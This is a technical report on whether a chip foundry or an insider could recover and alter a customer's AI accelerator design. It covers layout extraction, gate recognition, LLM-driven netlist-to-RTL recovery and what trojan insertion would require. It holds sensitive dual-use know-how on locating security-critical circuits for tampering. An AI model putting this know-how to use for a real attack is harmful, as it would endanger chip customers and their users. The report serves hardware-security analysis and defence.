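# What a leading-edge foundry can see and alter in a customer's AI chip design

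## How a chip design reaches the foundry, and what the claim of tampering assumes

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, mainly the multiplication of large matrices. NVIDIA, the best-known designer of these chips, does not manufacture them. Like most designers of advanced chips, it sends its finished designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for its leading products. *LIB-TRAP* (2026), a study of malicious circuits hidden in standard building blocks, notes that foundries also supply process design kits and libraries of standard cells. A process design kit holds the rules and device models for a manufacturing process, and standard cells are the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble a design.

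The customer therefore gives its complete design to another company to manufacture. For almost two decades, security researchers have asked whether someone at the foundry could add a hidden function to a design, and whether the customer would find out. Because a chip now has tens of billions of transistors, another question is whether someone with only the manufacturing files could understand the design well enough to alter it for a specific purpose.

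### From source description to packaged chip

A design begins as a specification in words. Engineers turn it into RTL (register-transfer level), a text that reads much like a computer program and specifies what each of the chip's registers should hold after each tick of the clock. For example, a very small piece of a chip might control access to a block of memory. The signal *request* is 1 when access is requested, and *locked* is 1 when access is forbidden. One line of the RTL sets *grant* to 1 at each tick if *request* is 1 and *locked* is 0, and to 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the language can see what that line is for.

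Logic synthesis, an automatic step, converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of standard cells and the wires that join them. For the memory guard, the software might use an inverter, which turns *request* into its opposite, and a NOR gate, whose output is 1 only when both of its inputs are 0. The NOR gate takes the inverted *request* and *locked* as inputs, so it outputs 1 only when *request* is 1 and *locked* is 0. A third cell, a flip-flop, stores the result until the next tick. In ordinary circuitry the inverter takes two transistors, the NOR gate four and the flip-flop about two dozen, so one line of RTL becomes three cells and about thirty transistors. With other settings, the software could use different cells that behave the same way.

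Engineers also add circuitry for testing. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, describes the extra wires and registers that give a tester access to the chip's internal state. The flip-flop behind *grant* becomes part of a scan chain, which a tester uses to load values into the registers, run a clock cycle and read out the result.

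The netlist specifies how cells connect but not where they sit. Placement and routing software positions each cell, builds the network that distributes the clock, and draws the wires in stacked layers of metal. The resulting layout is a file of geometric shapes sorted by layer, in GDSII format or its successor, OASIS. In the layout, the memory guard consists of patches of silicon, strips that cross them to form transistors, and short runs of metal. The wire for *locked* may come from the far side of a block, and its shape looks like that of neighbouring wires.

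The customer checks the file before sending it to the foundry. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni, in *Trojans in Early Design Steps*, place the usual checks along the design flow: simulation and formal verification of the logic, timing analysis, a design-rule check (whether the factory can make the shapes) and a comparison of the layout with the netlist. Timing analysis checks whether the signal from *request* gets through the inverter and the NOR gate to the flip-flop before the next clock tick. The time left over is called the timing slack. Handing over the file is called tape-out. These checks all happen before tape-out, so they cannot catch later changes to the file.

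The foundry, or a mask house working for it, then makes the masks, patterned plates that each carry the image of one layer. Machines print that image on a silicon wafer once for every chip, and further steps etch the pattern, add material or implant impurities before the next layer. After some months the wafer holds rows of finished dies, the bare chips. Testers sort them, and the good ones go into packages. The customer checks whether the first chips behave as intended, which is called post-silicon validation.

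### The size of the design

NVIDIA's H100 accelerator illustrates the scale of the design an attacker would face. Its full die, made in TSMC's 4N process, has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm² (NVIDIA, 2022), or about 98 million per square millimetre. The thirty transistors of the memory guard would make up one part in 2.7 billion of the total. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about sixty dies of this size, and a change in the masks would affect all of them.

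Much of the H100 consists of repeated blocks. The full die has 144 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks that do the computing, and each contains 128 units for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and four for matrix multiplication. NVIDIA enables 132 SMs in one version of the product and 114 in another, so it can still use dies in which some SMs are defective. An analyst who had worked out one SM would know most of how the other 143 work, but would have to study the cache, the memory controllers and the links to other chips separately.

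Later accelerators are larger. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists the B200, the next generation, at 208 billion transistors. NVIDIA says Rubin, its 2026 generation, has 336 billion transistors and 224 SMs on two dies, each as big as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. That is around 800 mm², according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). Rubin is made on TSMC's 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. If the two dies share the transistors equally, each has 168 billion, about twice as many as the H100 in about the same area.

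### Trojans and the people who could insert them

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit or manufacture. Sisejkovic and colleagues require the change to be intentional, since otherwise it is only a fault, and stealthy, since it has to survive testing. Most trojans have a trigger, which activates the trojan, and a payload, which produces the malicious effect. In the memory guard, the payload might be a gate that holds *grant* at 1 regardless of *locked*, and the trigger might be a few cells that detect some unusual event. Krieg (2023) explains in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* that rare events are preferred because a trigger that fired in normal operation could also fire during verification and reveal the trojan. Some trojans have no trigger and are always active.

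What an attacker can do depends heavily on who the attacker is, and the strongest attacker is the foundry as a whole. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) write that a fully malicious foundry has almost arbitrary control over the silicon, from the doping of single transistors to large changes in the layout. They hold that no practical defence exists against an attacker with no limits. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) narrows the problem by trusting the customer's design work and the testing of finished chips, and distrusting everything the foundry does in between. It also reports that the US government has named the untrusted foundry as the most significant weakness of the microelectronics supply chain.

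A rogue insider is one employee, or a small group, acting without the foundry's knowledge. Perez and Pagliarini (2021) made this assumption in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* and had trojans made in real silicon, though in a 65 nm process many generations older than the H100's. Their university, TalTech in Estonia, describes the imagined attacker as a single engineer with a few hours at most, and contrasts this with earlier work that tended to assume an adversary of unlimited skill. The insider has the files and the tools, but the colleagues who prepare the masks and watch the yield have no reason to help him.

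An outsider might intercept the layout on its way to the foundry, or break into the foundry's file storage or submission portal. Dorschel and colleagues group this outsider with the lone employee, because each alters a file that honest people then process as usual. But an employee may be able to look up the cell library and the process rules, while an outsider would have to steal them too.

Sisejkovic and colleagues try to express the effort of inserting a design-specific trojan as a formula, E = κ/τ. κ is the work of understanding the design, from 1 for RTL through 3 for a layout to 5 for a finished device, and τ is 1 in a trusted environment and 2 in an untrusted one. A foundry altering a layout scores 3/2, or 1.5, while an outside design house that holds the RTL scores only 0.5. These numbers are judgements, and the foundry's score assumes that its staff work without any control. A lone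 engineer in an otherwise honest foundry looks more like the trusted case, for which the formula gives 3. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe that combination, a layout in a trusted environment, as the case of highest effort, with no known example. They also consider attackers who cooperate, such as an employee of the design company who tells the others what the chip is and where it will go. Such help would remove much of the work that κ represents.

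### The public record

No public source confirms that a foundry, or anyone inside one, has put a trojan into a customer's chip. Schneier's *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (2018) reproduces an abstract by Georg Becker and colleagues, which says that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Krieg wrote the same in 2023, and in 2026 Dorschel and colleagues were still using test cases in which the mismatched cells were other researchers' stand-ins for trojans. Current worries about AI hardware focus on other threats. Osborne's *AI's hidden attack surface* (30 November 2026) leads with attacks on GPU memory, ways around firmware protection and counterfeit chips.

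Some people have blamed trojans, on speculation alone, for a Syrian radar system's failure to warn of an air strike. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server motherboards from the American company Super Micro. The companies involved denied it, and Takshashila Institution's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024) found that no definitive evidence had emerged. Even if true, the story is about parts added to circuit boards and involves no foundry. The security researcher Sergei Skorobogatov did report a backdoor in a chip's silicon, but his *Silicon scanning reveals hidden backdoors in semiconductor chips* also points out that insiders at the design house can put backdoors there.

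Sceptics think no such tampering is on record because the attack makes little sense. Polian and colleagues imagine a military system that shuts itself down when it leaves its permitted location. A foundry could find the location check and disconnect its output, which is a tiny change. But the foundry would gain nothing directly, and an illegitimate buyer who wanted to bribe it would hardly know which foundry to approach. There are few foundries, they cannot move their equipment quickly, and discovery would bring enormous legal claims and ruin their reputation. New Electronics' *Trojans aren't restricted to the software domain* adds that criminals have easier targets, and that states may prefer to work with a manufacturer openly or get secrets some other way.

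The argument about the bribe does not apply to AI accelerators, since NVIDIA publishes the name of the foundry and the process. The argument from reputation is better, but concern for reputation mainly restrains the foundry as a company. It does much less to deter an employee paid by a foreign state, or an intruder who is never identified. Polian and colleagues make the same distinction about design software, where they consider the vendor well deterred and a network intruder far less so.

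The other reply to the sceptics is that a good trojan would stay out of the public record, because it lies dormant and few people look for it. TalTech notes that inspection by X-ray or electron microscope is not common practice. It destroys the chip or takes a long time, so it appeals only to someone who already suspects a problem. Sisejkovic and colleagues doubt that a company which found an infected chip would announce it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a trojan in a product had a 5% chance of ever becoming public. If there were one such trojan in the world, there would be a 95% chance that none would be public. If there were fifty, each equally and independently likely to become public, that chance would fall to about 8%. The lack of public cases is therefore some evidence against widespread tampering, but very little against a single careful operation.

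Without real cases to study, researchers have had to invent their own. Krieg examined 83 designs from TrustHUB, the standard public collection of sample trojans, and judged only three of them effective. This result gives defenders limited reassurance about foundries. For example, one sample failed partly because it came with extra source files that a customer would notice, but a foundry does not hand over source files.

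### The claim in seven premises

Seven conditions must all hold for a foundry, or someone inside it, to tamper usefully with an accelerator without being caught.

1. The adversary can recover the circuit from what it holds. It has to get from shapes back to cells and wires, and see that a certain patch of layout is an inverter, a NOR gate and a flip-flop.
2. It can find a place where a small change matters. Knowing that a cell is a NOR gate is a long way from knowing that it guards a block of memory.
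3. It has a kind of change that does useful harm, such as leaking data, opening a protected function or spoiling results at a chosen moment.
4. It can fit the change in and meet timing. Added cells need space and wires, and they use up slack on the paths they touch.
5. It can get the change into the masks unnoticed and without loss of yield, the share of dies that work.
6. The altered chip passes the customer's electrical tests, including scan test and post-silicon validation.
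7. The change escapes physical inspection, if the customer takes a chip apart layer by layer and compares it with the layout.

A foundry acting as a whole can easily satisfy the fifth premise, but a lone employee may find it very hard. The first two matter only to an attacker who wants to control the effect of the tampering. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a trojan made of a single gate that sometimes inverts the signal on a randomly chosen wire. Anyone with the layout could insert one without understanding the design, but its effect would be random, and it might never fire or might fire during testing.

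A larger trojan makes some of the remaining premises easier to meet and others harder. It can do more, but it needs more room and leaves more to find in testing or under a microscope. Swapping one existing cell for another needs no free space, but the attacker has to find a cell whose replacement achieves something worth the risk.

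## What the foundry receives and what circuit it can recover from it

An attacker who wants to control the effect of a change must know what circuit is on the chip. For the memory guard, the attacker has to identify an inverter, a NOR gate and a flip-flop from shapes on numbered layers, and work out how they are connected. The difficulty depends partly on the layout file and partly on what else the foundry knows.

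### What is in the layout file

A GDSII file is a collection of named cells. Each cell contains polygons, and every polygon has a layer number, which distinguishes, for example, a wire on the third level of metal from part of a transistor. A cell can also contain references to other cells, with a position and orientation for each. The file therefore needs to store the shapes of a NOR gate only once, and every NOR gate of that type on the chip is a short reference to them. Larger blocks nest in the same way, and the top cell is the whole die.

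The names in the file can be informative, because library cells are usually named for their function and drive strength, and engineers tend to name blocks after what they do. The file may also include text labels on block pins and power supplies, which checking software uses. The foundry doesn't need any of these names to make the chip, so a cautious customer can rename its blocks and remove the labels before tape-out.

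The file does not contain the RTL, the timing constraints (such as the intended clock speed), or the firmware that will run on the chip's internal controllers. A wire inside a block is only a set of shapes, with no label to identify it as, for example, the *locked* signal. No document explains what any block is for. According to Perez and Pagliarini, an engineering change order (ECO), a small edit to a finished layout, requires the process data, the cell library, the netlist and the timing constraints. The rogue employee in their scenario already has the process data and the library, but he has to extract the netlist and estimate the constraints.

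An employee may not see the file in its original form. According to Siemens' *Unlocking post tapeout flow scalability and performance with cloud computing* (2025), flattened layouts are common in processing after tape-out. Flattening replaces every reference to a cell with the cell's shapes, which removes the cell names and boundaries. Siemens' software then breaks the work into many small tasks. An engineer who works only on mask data might see polygons without cell names from one part of the die, while a colleague who receives the customer's original file would have the full hierarchy.

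### What else the foundry may know

The foundry always has the process rules, because it writes them. They specify which combinations of shapes form a transistor and which layers connect to each other. AWS says some layout checks on a 5 nm production chip from Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit behind the Trainium AI accelerators, used TSMC's stock rules. The foundry normally has the cell library too. Perez and Pagliarini note that only a handful of libraries exist for each advanced process, and that the foundry or a company it licenses typically supplies them.

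NVIDIA may be a partial exception. *Taming Advanced Node Physical Verification* (Kanagaratnam, 2026) reports a talk by NVIDIA engineer Sudhir Agarwal, whose team checks layouts ranging from standard cells to whole chips. This suggests NVIDIA draws at least some of its own cells, which would not be in TSMC's library. But TSMC would still have the cells' shapes and the rules for reading them. An analyst would need to work out each new cell only once, and most cells have at most a few dozen transistors.

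Foundries commonly have other sources of knowledge about a customer's design, but whether they do for a particular accelerator depends on contracts that are rarely public. One source is the merging of blocks after tape-out. The foundry or another supplier may give the customer only the outline and pins of a memory or an interface circuit, and the foundry then inserts the full layout. The foundry therefore knows the block better than the customer does, and the customer lacks a complete set of shapes to compare with the finished chip.

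If the foundry tests the wafers, it also needs the test patterns, which are the values to load into the scan chains and the results to expect. These add little to the netlist, which the foundry can extract anyway and simulate in software. An attacker would mainly use them to learn which tests an altered chip has to pass. Many designers send their wafers to a separate test company, in which case the foundry may never receive the patterns.

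When chips fail, the foundry and the customer may also exchange data to find out why. Diagnosis software combines the failed test results with the netlist and the layout to identify the wire or cell most likely to be defective. A customer that sends its netlist for this purpose may reveal the original names of registers and blocks. It can avoid this by running the software itself and sending only the coordinates of the suspected defect.

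The foundry would learn most if it, or a partner, did the layout work. Some chip companies stop at the netlist, or even at the RTL, and pay a design-service firm to do the rest. Global Unichip, whose largest shareholder is TSMC, is one such firm. TSMC's partner programme, which includes design-service firms, has more than ninety members, according to Design & Reuse's *Inside TSMC's Evolving Design Ecosystem*, a repost of an interview with TSMC's Aveek Sarkar in September 2026. A synthesised netlist usually keeps the names of registers, so the flip-flop in the memory guard would probably still have *grant* in its name. Outsourced layout matters more for small designers than for NVIDIA. Kanagaratnam describes a team inside NVIDIA that checks layouts from daily design work through to tape-out, so NVIDIA probably draws its own.

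TSMC's AI Design Kit, which it showed in Munich on 27 November 2026, does not obviously change what customers hand over. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Unveils an AI Design Kit That Lets AI Agents Design Chips*, describes it as a package of process data and design methods that AI agents can use for placement and routing, starting with TSMC's upcoming A14 process. The information goes from the foundry to the customer. For large projects, TSMC proposes that the coordinating agent run at the customer's own site. The kit does not cover architecture or logic design, so customers would have no reason to give TSMC their RTL. They would share more only if they let the agents work on computers TSMC could access, and Faisal mentions no such arrangement.

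### From shapes to a netlist

Software first finds the transistors. A transistor exists wherever a strip of gate material crosses a patch of active silicon, and the surrounding layers show whether it is n-type or p-type. The software then traces the wires. Shapes that touch on the same metal layer belong to one wire, as do shapes on neighbouring layers joined by a via (a small vertical connection). The output is a list of transistors and the wires connected to their terminals.

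Chip designers run such software before every tape-out as part of the layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check. The tool extracts a circuit from the shapes in the layout, then compares it with the customer's netlist. A foundry without that netlist can still extract the circuit, but it cannot make the comparison.

In *ReGDS*, Rajarathnam, Lin and colleagues tested how much of a design a foundry could recover. They made layouts of 38 known circuits with TSMC's commercial 40 nm library, the largest being a RISC-V processor module with 7.4 million transistors. They then ran a commercial layout-versus-schematic (LVS) tool on the layouts, giving it the netlist of a single inverter as a placeholder. The comparison failed, as expected, but the tool still extracted the complete transistor circuit.

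Their own program then grouped the transistors into logic gates. It treats the circuit as a graph in which each transistor is a point and a line joins any two transistors that share a wire. A number on the line encodes how they are connected. Each transistor has two end terminals and a control terminal that determines whether current flows between the ends. A wire that joins the control terminals of two transistors scores 32, one that joins an end of each scores 8, and one that joins an end of one to the control terminal of the other scores 2. The program adds 1 if each transistor also has an end tied to its own body, which happens next to a power supply or ground.

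The NOR gate in the memory guard has four transistors. Its two n-type transistors sit side by side between the output and ground and share both wires, so they score 8 + 8 + 1 = 17. The two p-type transistors form a chain from the power supply to the output and share only the wire between them, which scores 8. Each input controls one transistor of each type. The pair whose p-type transistor is next to the output shares the control wire and the output wire, scoring 32 + 8 = 40. The other input's pair scores 32 + 1 = 33. The last line, between that second pair's n-type transistor and the p-type transistor next to the output, scores 8. A NAND gate has the same five scores with the transistor types exchanged, so the graph must also record each transistor's type.

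The program looks for such patterns in the extracted circuit. No known method can quickly find one graph inside another in every case, and in the worst case the search time grows very rapidly with the size of the larger graph. Rajarathnam and colleagues kept the search manageable by searching one part of the layout hierarchy at a time. They also searched for gates in groups, based partly on how often each gate occurs, and removed the transistors they had identified before continuing. They recognised some complex gates in pieces, such as a multiplexer made of an inverter and two switches.

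The choice of numbers matters because a transistor's two ends are interchangeable, so an extracted netlist can list them in either order. An earlier coding scheme treated the two orders as different circuits. It identified only about 40% of the transistors in the circuits it could finish within a week, and took two days on one with 1,410 transistors. The ReGDS program identified every transistor in all 38 circuits. It took 0.03 seconds on the 1,410-transistor circuit, and about 16 minutes on the RISC-V module using a four-core desktop computer.

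A recovered netlist can differ from the original even when the figure is 100%. In one circuit, 333 gates became 379, mainly because the program reads an AND gate as a NAND gate followed by an inverter. Rajarathnam and colleagues therefore used a commercial tool to check that the two netlists behaved the same way. They could check the four circuits with the most flip-flops, including the RISC-V module, only in parts. The extra inverters hardly matter to an attacker, who can see from the layout which cell is there.

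Designers have proposed ways to hide a circuit from the foundry, but these offer little protection. Camouflaged cells look alike under a microscope but work differently, and the foundry has to know the difference to make them. Logic locking adds gates that make the chip malfunction without a secret key. Rajarathnam and colleagues extracted locked versions of a small circuit and recovered the whole key, which was up to 122 bits long, in at most about 14 seconds. The key-finding method they used normally needs a working chip to query, which a foundry might not have until the product is on sale. Perez and Pagliarini judge both techniques unsuitable for large-scale production.

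Recovery is much harder without the library and process rules, as Rajarathnam and colleagues acknowledge. An outsider who had stolen only the layout would not know for certain which layer was which. Someone with only a finished chip would have an even harder task. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes the steps: removing the package, stripping the die layer by layer, photographing each layer in an electron microscope, aligning the images and identifying the shapes. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and the analyst may also have to reconstruct the cell library from the images. The foundry can skip all of this because it already has the exact shapes.

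Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key findings for only seven of the 30 sets of published software and data in their review, which is a reason for caution about academic results. For a foundry, however, the most important step uses commercial software that customers run at every tape-out, so it does not require a research prototype.

### Whether it works on 80 billion transistors

The H100 has more than 10,000 times as many transistors as the largest ReGDS circuit. If the time for recognising gates grows in proportion to the transistor count, the same desktop computer would need about 117 days for the H100's 80 billion transistors at its speed on the RISC-V module. But the speed varied a lot between circuits. The job would take about a week at the rate for an encryption circuit with 1.5 million transistors, and almost nine months at the rate for a signal-processing circuit of similar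 size. Rajarathnam and colleagues attribute this variation to the size of the largest undivided piece of layout. Separate pieces can go to separate machines, so a hundred such desktops could finish the nine-month job in under three days if the work divided evenly.

A flattened layout would be harder for this program because it is one enormous piece, but an analyst can divide the circuit at the transistors' control terminals. The transistors in a simple logic gate connect to each other at their ends, while the gate's output normally leads to the control terminals of the next gate. If the analyst ignores the power supplies, cutting at those terminals produces small groups, often of only a few transistors each. Engineers have long used this method to analyse circuits at the transistor level. The job is easier still if the file keeps the original hierarchy, because it then contains a reference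 to the library cell at each position, and the software only has to trace the wires between the cells.

There is direct evidence that transistors and wires can be extracted from the layout of a full-size chip. Kanagaratnam reports that NVIDIA's engineers completed all their layout checks, including LVS, on a very large GPU in a leading process in less than 24 hours. The article mentions designs with more than 100 billion transistors but doesn't give a count for that GPU. It appears on the website of Synopsys, which sells the software, so it is partly advertising. Still, NVIDIA has to compare layout and netlist before each tape-out whichever tool it uses, and that comparison requires extracting the circuit.

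Ordinary servers can run LVS. AWS used one 64-core server to run it on the Annapurna chip, and found that a terabyte of memory was far more than the job needed. For a larger system of several dies, a design-rule check or LVS job can run for days on hundreds of cores, according to Synopsys' *How Cloud-Based IC Verification Cuts Design Rule Check Runtime*.

Some of the most impressive published figures are for design-rule checks, which involve no netlist. insideHPC's *AMD Verifies Vega20 GPU in Record Time on Azure* (2019) reports two verification passes in about 19 hours on a GPU with 13.2 billion transistors, using up to 4,140 cores. These checks have since become more demanding. Synopsys mentions more than 15,000 complex rules at 3 nm and tens of thousands of processor hours for a single full-chip run. At an assumed five US cents per core-hour, 50,000 hours would cost $2,500. Even if extraction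 needed as much computing, the cost would not deter a foundry or a state.

A long job on hundreds of cores could attract attention to a lone employee, so he would do better to extract only the part of the die that interests him. Perez and Pagliarini needed 17 minutes to extract their whole 65 nm test chip, and a region of similar size on an accelerator would be a modest job for one server. He would first have to choose the region, though, and polygons alone would give him little help.

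### How much of the chip is different

A foundry analysing the whole H100 can save work because so much of the design repeats. The chip has 80 billion transistors and 144 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), so each SM has at most 556 million transistors. The actual number is lower because the die also contains cache, memory controllers and links. At the speed it reached on the RISC-V module, the ReGDS program would need at most about 20 hours on its desktop computer to recognise the gates in one SM.

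The amount of distinct circuitry on the whole die is harder to bound. If one SM has *s* transistors, the other 143 copies add nothing new, so at most 80 billion − 143*s* transistors remain to analyse. That number depends heavily on the share of transistors in the SMs, which NVIDIA's headline figures don't give.

| Assumed share in SMs | Transistors in one SM | Outside the SMs | Distinct circuitry, at most |
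|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 billion | 40 billion | 40.3 billion |
| 75% | 0.42 billion | 20 billion | 20.4 billion |
| 90% | 0.50 billion | 8 billion | 8.5 billion |
| 100% | 0.56 billion | none | 0.56 billion |

The last row is impossible in practice, and in the others nearly all the circuitry counted as distinct lies outside the SMs, where much of it also repeats. The full die has twelve memory controllers and 60 MB of second-level cache. At the usual six transistors per bit, the cache contains about 3 billion transistors in copies of one tiny circuit. As an illustration, if 75% of the transistors were in SMs and everything else came in twelve identical copies, the distinct circuitry would be about 2.1 billion transistors, or three days' work for the same desktop. Each SM also contains repeated parts, including its 128 arithmetic units, which would reduce the total further.

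By the same division, NVIDIA's Rubin has at most 1.5 billion transistors per SM (336 billion transistors across 224 SMs). This ceiling is 2.7 times the H100's, although Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors in all.

These savings assume that the copies are the same in the layout as well as in the RTL. Designers of large chips commonly finish the layout of a block once and place it many times, in which case the file contains one description of the SM and 144 references to it. If the placement software had handled each SM separately, the cells and wires would be in different positions in each one. An analyst could still match the SMs, but only after extracting all 144. In either case, the analyst would have to separately analyze the wires between blocks and any control circuit that exists only once.

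## How far the recovered circuit can be understood

The recovered netlist of an accelerator is a list of billions of unnamed cells. How much of their meaning an attacker has to work out depends on what he wants the trojan to do.

Full understanding would mean having readable RTL for the whole chip and knowing what each part is for. Local understanding means recognising one block and its key registers, such as the memory guard and the register that supplies *locked*. With blind insertion, the attacker chooses a point in the circuit from structural clues alone. He may notice that a signal rarely changes, or that a register looks like part of a control unit, without knowing what either does.

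An attacker can build a working trojan without understanding the whole circuit. Spoiling results at random requires the least understanding. To defeat the memory guard, he would have to identify *grant*, find out whether 1 means access or refusal, and have some idea of what the memory contains, but he would not need to know how the chip multiplies matrices. To leak a secret, he may need to understand several parts of the chip, because the secret, the event that starts the leak and the route out of the chip can be in different blocks.

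*T-TER* (2019), a study of protective wiring, points out that a layout is harder to edit than RTL or a netlist, where the meaning of a design is easier to read. The attacker also has to identify a security-critical wire and connect the trojan to it.

### How analysts recover meaning from gates

In their survey, Karadağ and colleagues found 77 papers on netlist analysis and divided the work into four stages. The analyst splits the netlist into groups of gates, identifies what each group does, reconstructs the algorithm the groups carry out together, and finally interprets that algorithm in the setting where the chip is used.

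The splitting often starts with words, such as a 32-bit number whose 32 flip-flops the netlist lists separately. If the memory guard compares each requested address with a 32-bit limit, the flip-flops that hold the limit would all load a new value on the same control signal, and each would feed a similar piece of comparison logic. They would also tend to sit close together on the chip. Software can use these similarities to group the 32 bits, and once it has identified one word, it can often find the next by examining the logic connected to the first. The analyst can then trace data from register to register instead of following single wires.

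Control logic usually looks different. A state machine is a circuit that moves between a fixed set of states, for example *idle*, *checking* and *granted*. Its next state depends on its current one, so wires run from the register that holds its state, through logic, and back into the same register. In graph theory, this loop is part of a strongly connected component, a group of points that can all reach one another, and a standard algorithm finds such groups quickly.

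HAL, an open-source program from Ruhr University Bochum, put this into practice. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019) describes how it finds the loops, works out the rule for the next state and then tries every state the machine can reach. This is easy for a machine with five state bits, which has at most 32 states, but a machine with 40 could have about a trillion. HAL was semi-automatic. It displayed the netlist as a graph, and an analyst decided which loop was the right one and what it meant.

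The analyst can also search the netlist for parts that match the structure or behaviour of known blocks, using a library of adders, multipliers, counters and similar circuits. If a group of gates seems to be an adder, a solver can then prove it. Researchers have also used the distinctive structure of ciphers to find them in unlabelled netlists, which would help an attacker who wants an encryption key.

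Recent work trains neural networks to label each gate with the type of block it belongs to. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, report that an existing network scored 97.1% on a set of small arithmetic circuits. The score fell to 92.8% when they rebuilt the test circuits with different adder and multiplier designs. Training on circuits written by language models, some of them faulty, raised it to 94.5%. They blame a shortage of labelled examples, since companies keep realistic designs secret. A foundry has an advantage because it holds many real layouts and knows the labels for the memories and interface circuits it supplies.

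Karadağ and colleagues criticise much of this research for idealised assumptions. Almost all the methods assume an error-free netlist, which is reasonable for a foundry but not for someone who photographs a finished chip. Other assumptions would cause the foundry more trouble. Some researchers tested their methods on circuits that contained only arithmetic, or in which the design software had not merged logic across block boundaries. Several methods for finding state machines rely on small, separate feedback loops, but feedback in real designs often joins control and data into one very large loop.

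The survey also found no fully automatic way to understand a design from its netlist. Different tools made incompatible assumptions, many needed thresholds set by hand, and researchers had proposed only manual analysis by experts for the last stage. But the survey's search for papers ended in December 2025, and work published in November 2026 changes some of these findings.

### AI recovery of readable RTL

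*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) presents LOCA, a method in which large language models rewrite a netlist as RTL. The paper lists a foundry that can modify a layout as one possible attacker. The models received flattened netlists without names, even for the inputs and outputs, and had no specification or working chip to compare with.

LOCA divides the netlist into logic cones. The cone of a flip-flop is all the logic that determines its next value, traced back to other flip-flops or to the inputs of the design. The cone of *grant* consists of the inverter and the NOR gate, traced back to *request* and *locked*. LOCA groups related flip-flops, such as the bits of a counter, and gives the combined cone of each group to a separate AI agent. It splits a cone of more than 600 gates among several agents.

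Each agent writes compact RTL for its piece. A formal tool either proves that the RTL behaves like the gates or returns a case where they differ, and the agent can retry up to twice. If it still fails, LOCA keeps the original gates, so incorrect RTL never enters the result. Other agents join the pieces and simplify them, with a proof after each step and another for the whole design.

Equivalence alone would be too weak a test, because an exact copy of the gates would pass. Efe and colleagues therefore measure how much of the Boolean logic has disappeared:

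R = 1 − (Boolean operators in the answer ÷ Boolean operators in the netlist)

In a four-bit counter, for example, the lowest bit flips at every tick, and each higher bit flips when all the bits below it are 1. The gate-level version uses six Boolean operators (one NOT, three XORs and two ANDs). The readable RTL is *count + 1*, which uses none, so R is 100%. Efe and colleagues counted a recovery as a success if the proof held and R was above 60%.

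LOCA succeeded at least once in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and design tested, compared with six when a model received the whole netlist in one prompt. It succeeded in 88 of 119 runs, while the single-prompt method succeeded in seven of 152 replies. The median cost with a cheap model was less than a dollar. Other solvers confirmed 147 of 152 successful results and ran out of time on the remaining five.

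The largest design the final version recovered was a 4,909-gate controller for a serial interface, which it recovered in one of four runs. It recovered a tiny 1,648-gate RISC-V processor in all three runs. An earlier version had recovered a 20,794-gate subset of Intel's 80386 processor in one of two runs.

Size does not explain all the failures. Two Claude models failed in all 13 runs on a controller with only 111 gates, but GPT-6.1-sol recovered it in three out of three, so the result depends heavily on the model. All three runs on a DES encryption circuit with 3,375 gates failed. How the netlist was divided also mattered. On the two designs where Efe and colleagues tried other ways of dividing it, none led to a recovery, even when the pieces were about as large as LOCA's cones. They think a model needs the complete rule for a group of related bits.

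Many of the test designs are public, so a model might have remembered them. To test this, Efe and colleagues changed one public serial controller in four places. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered the original from the whole netlist in four of five replies, but for the altered version it only returned copies of the gates. LOCA, using the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, recovered the altered version in all three runs. This matters for accelerators because their RTL is secret, so a model is unlikely to have seen it.

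The recovered RTL seems useful. On one design, Haiku answered 44% of questions about the circuit's behaviour correctly when it had something close to the raw gates, and 82–87% when R was at least 40%. Efe and colleagues also asked Haiku to make small changes to two circuits of roughly 500 to 600 gates. It succeeded in all ten attempts with recovered RTL and in seven of ten with the netlist. The seven successes suggest that a cheap model can sometimes modify a small circuit correctly without recovered RTL.

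*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with much larger circuits, but only combinational ones, which have no registers and so no memory of earlier inputs. A language model directs specialised tools that try inputs, fit formulas and check the results. In one circuit, a sum of two inputs contributed 511 to the output when it equalled 511, but −512 when it equalled 512. The model inferred that the circuit stored the sum as a signed ten-bit number, and the corrected RTL passed the proof.

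RTLREX recovered all 30 netlists from a 2022 design contest, and Tang and colleagues formally proved every result. Two earlier methods had managed 23 and 26. The largest netlist had 91,584 gates and turned out to be a sum of 13 products. It has 830 input bits, so nobody could test every input. Instead, the proof uses algebra for the additions. A half adder, for example, takes two bits *a* and *b* and outputs a sum bit *s* and a carry bit *c*. If the bits are treated as the numbers 0 and 1, then

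s = a + b − 2ab and c = ab, so s + 2c = a + b.

By applying identities like this throughout a circuit, the checker can reduce the difference between the netlist's output and the RTL's output to zero.

Tang and colleagues also tested RTLREX on 100 truth tables with 8 to 16 input bits. It reproduced every table exactly, but 20 of its answers remained bit-level logic that did not show the function's higher-level purpose. The other 80 included many functions on the 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers that AI chips use. Identifying arithmetic helps an attacker mainly by letting him set much of it aside and concentrate on the remaining control logic.

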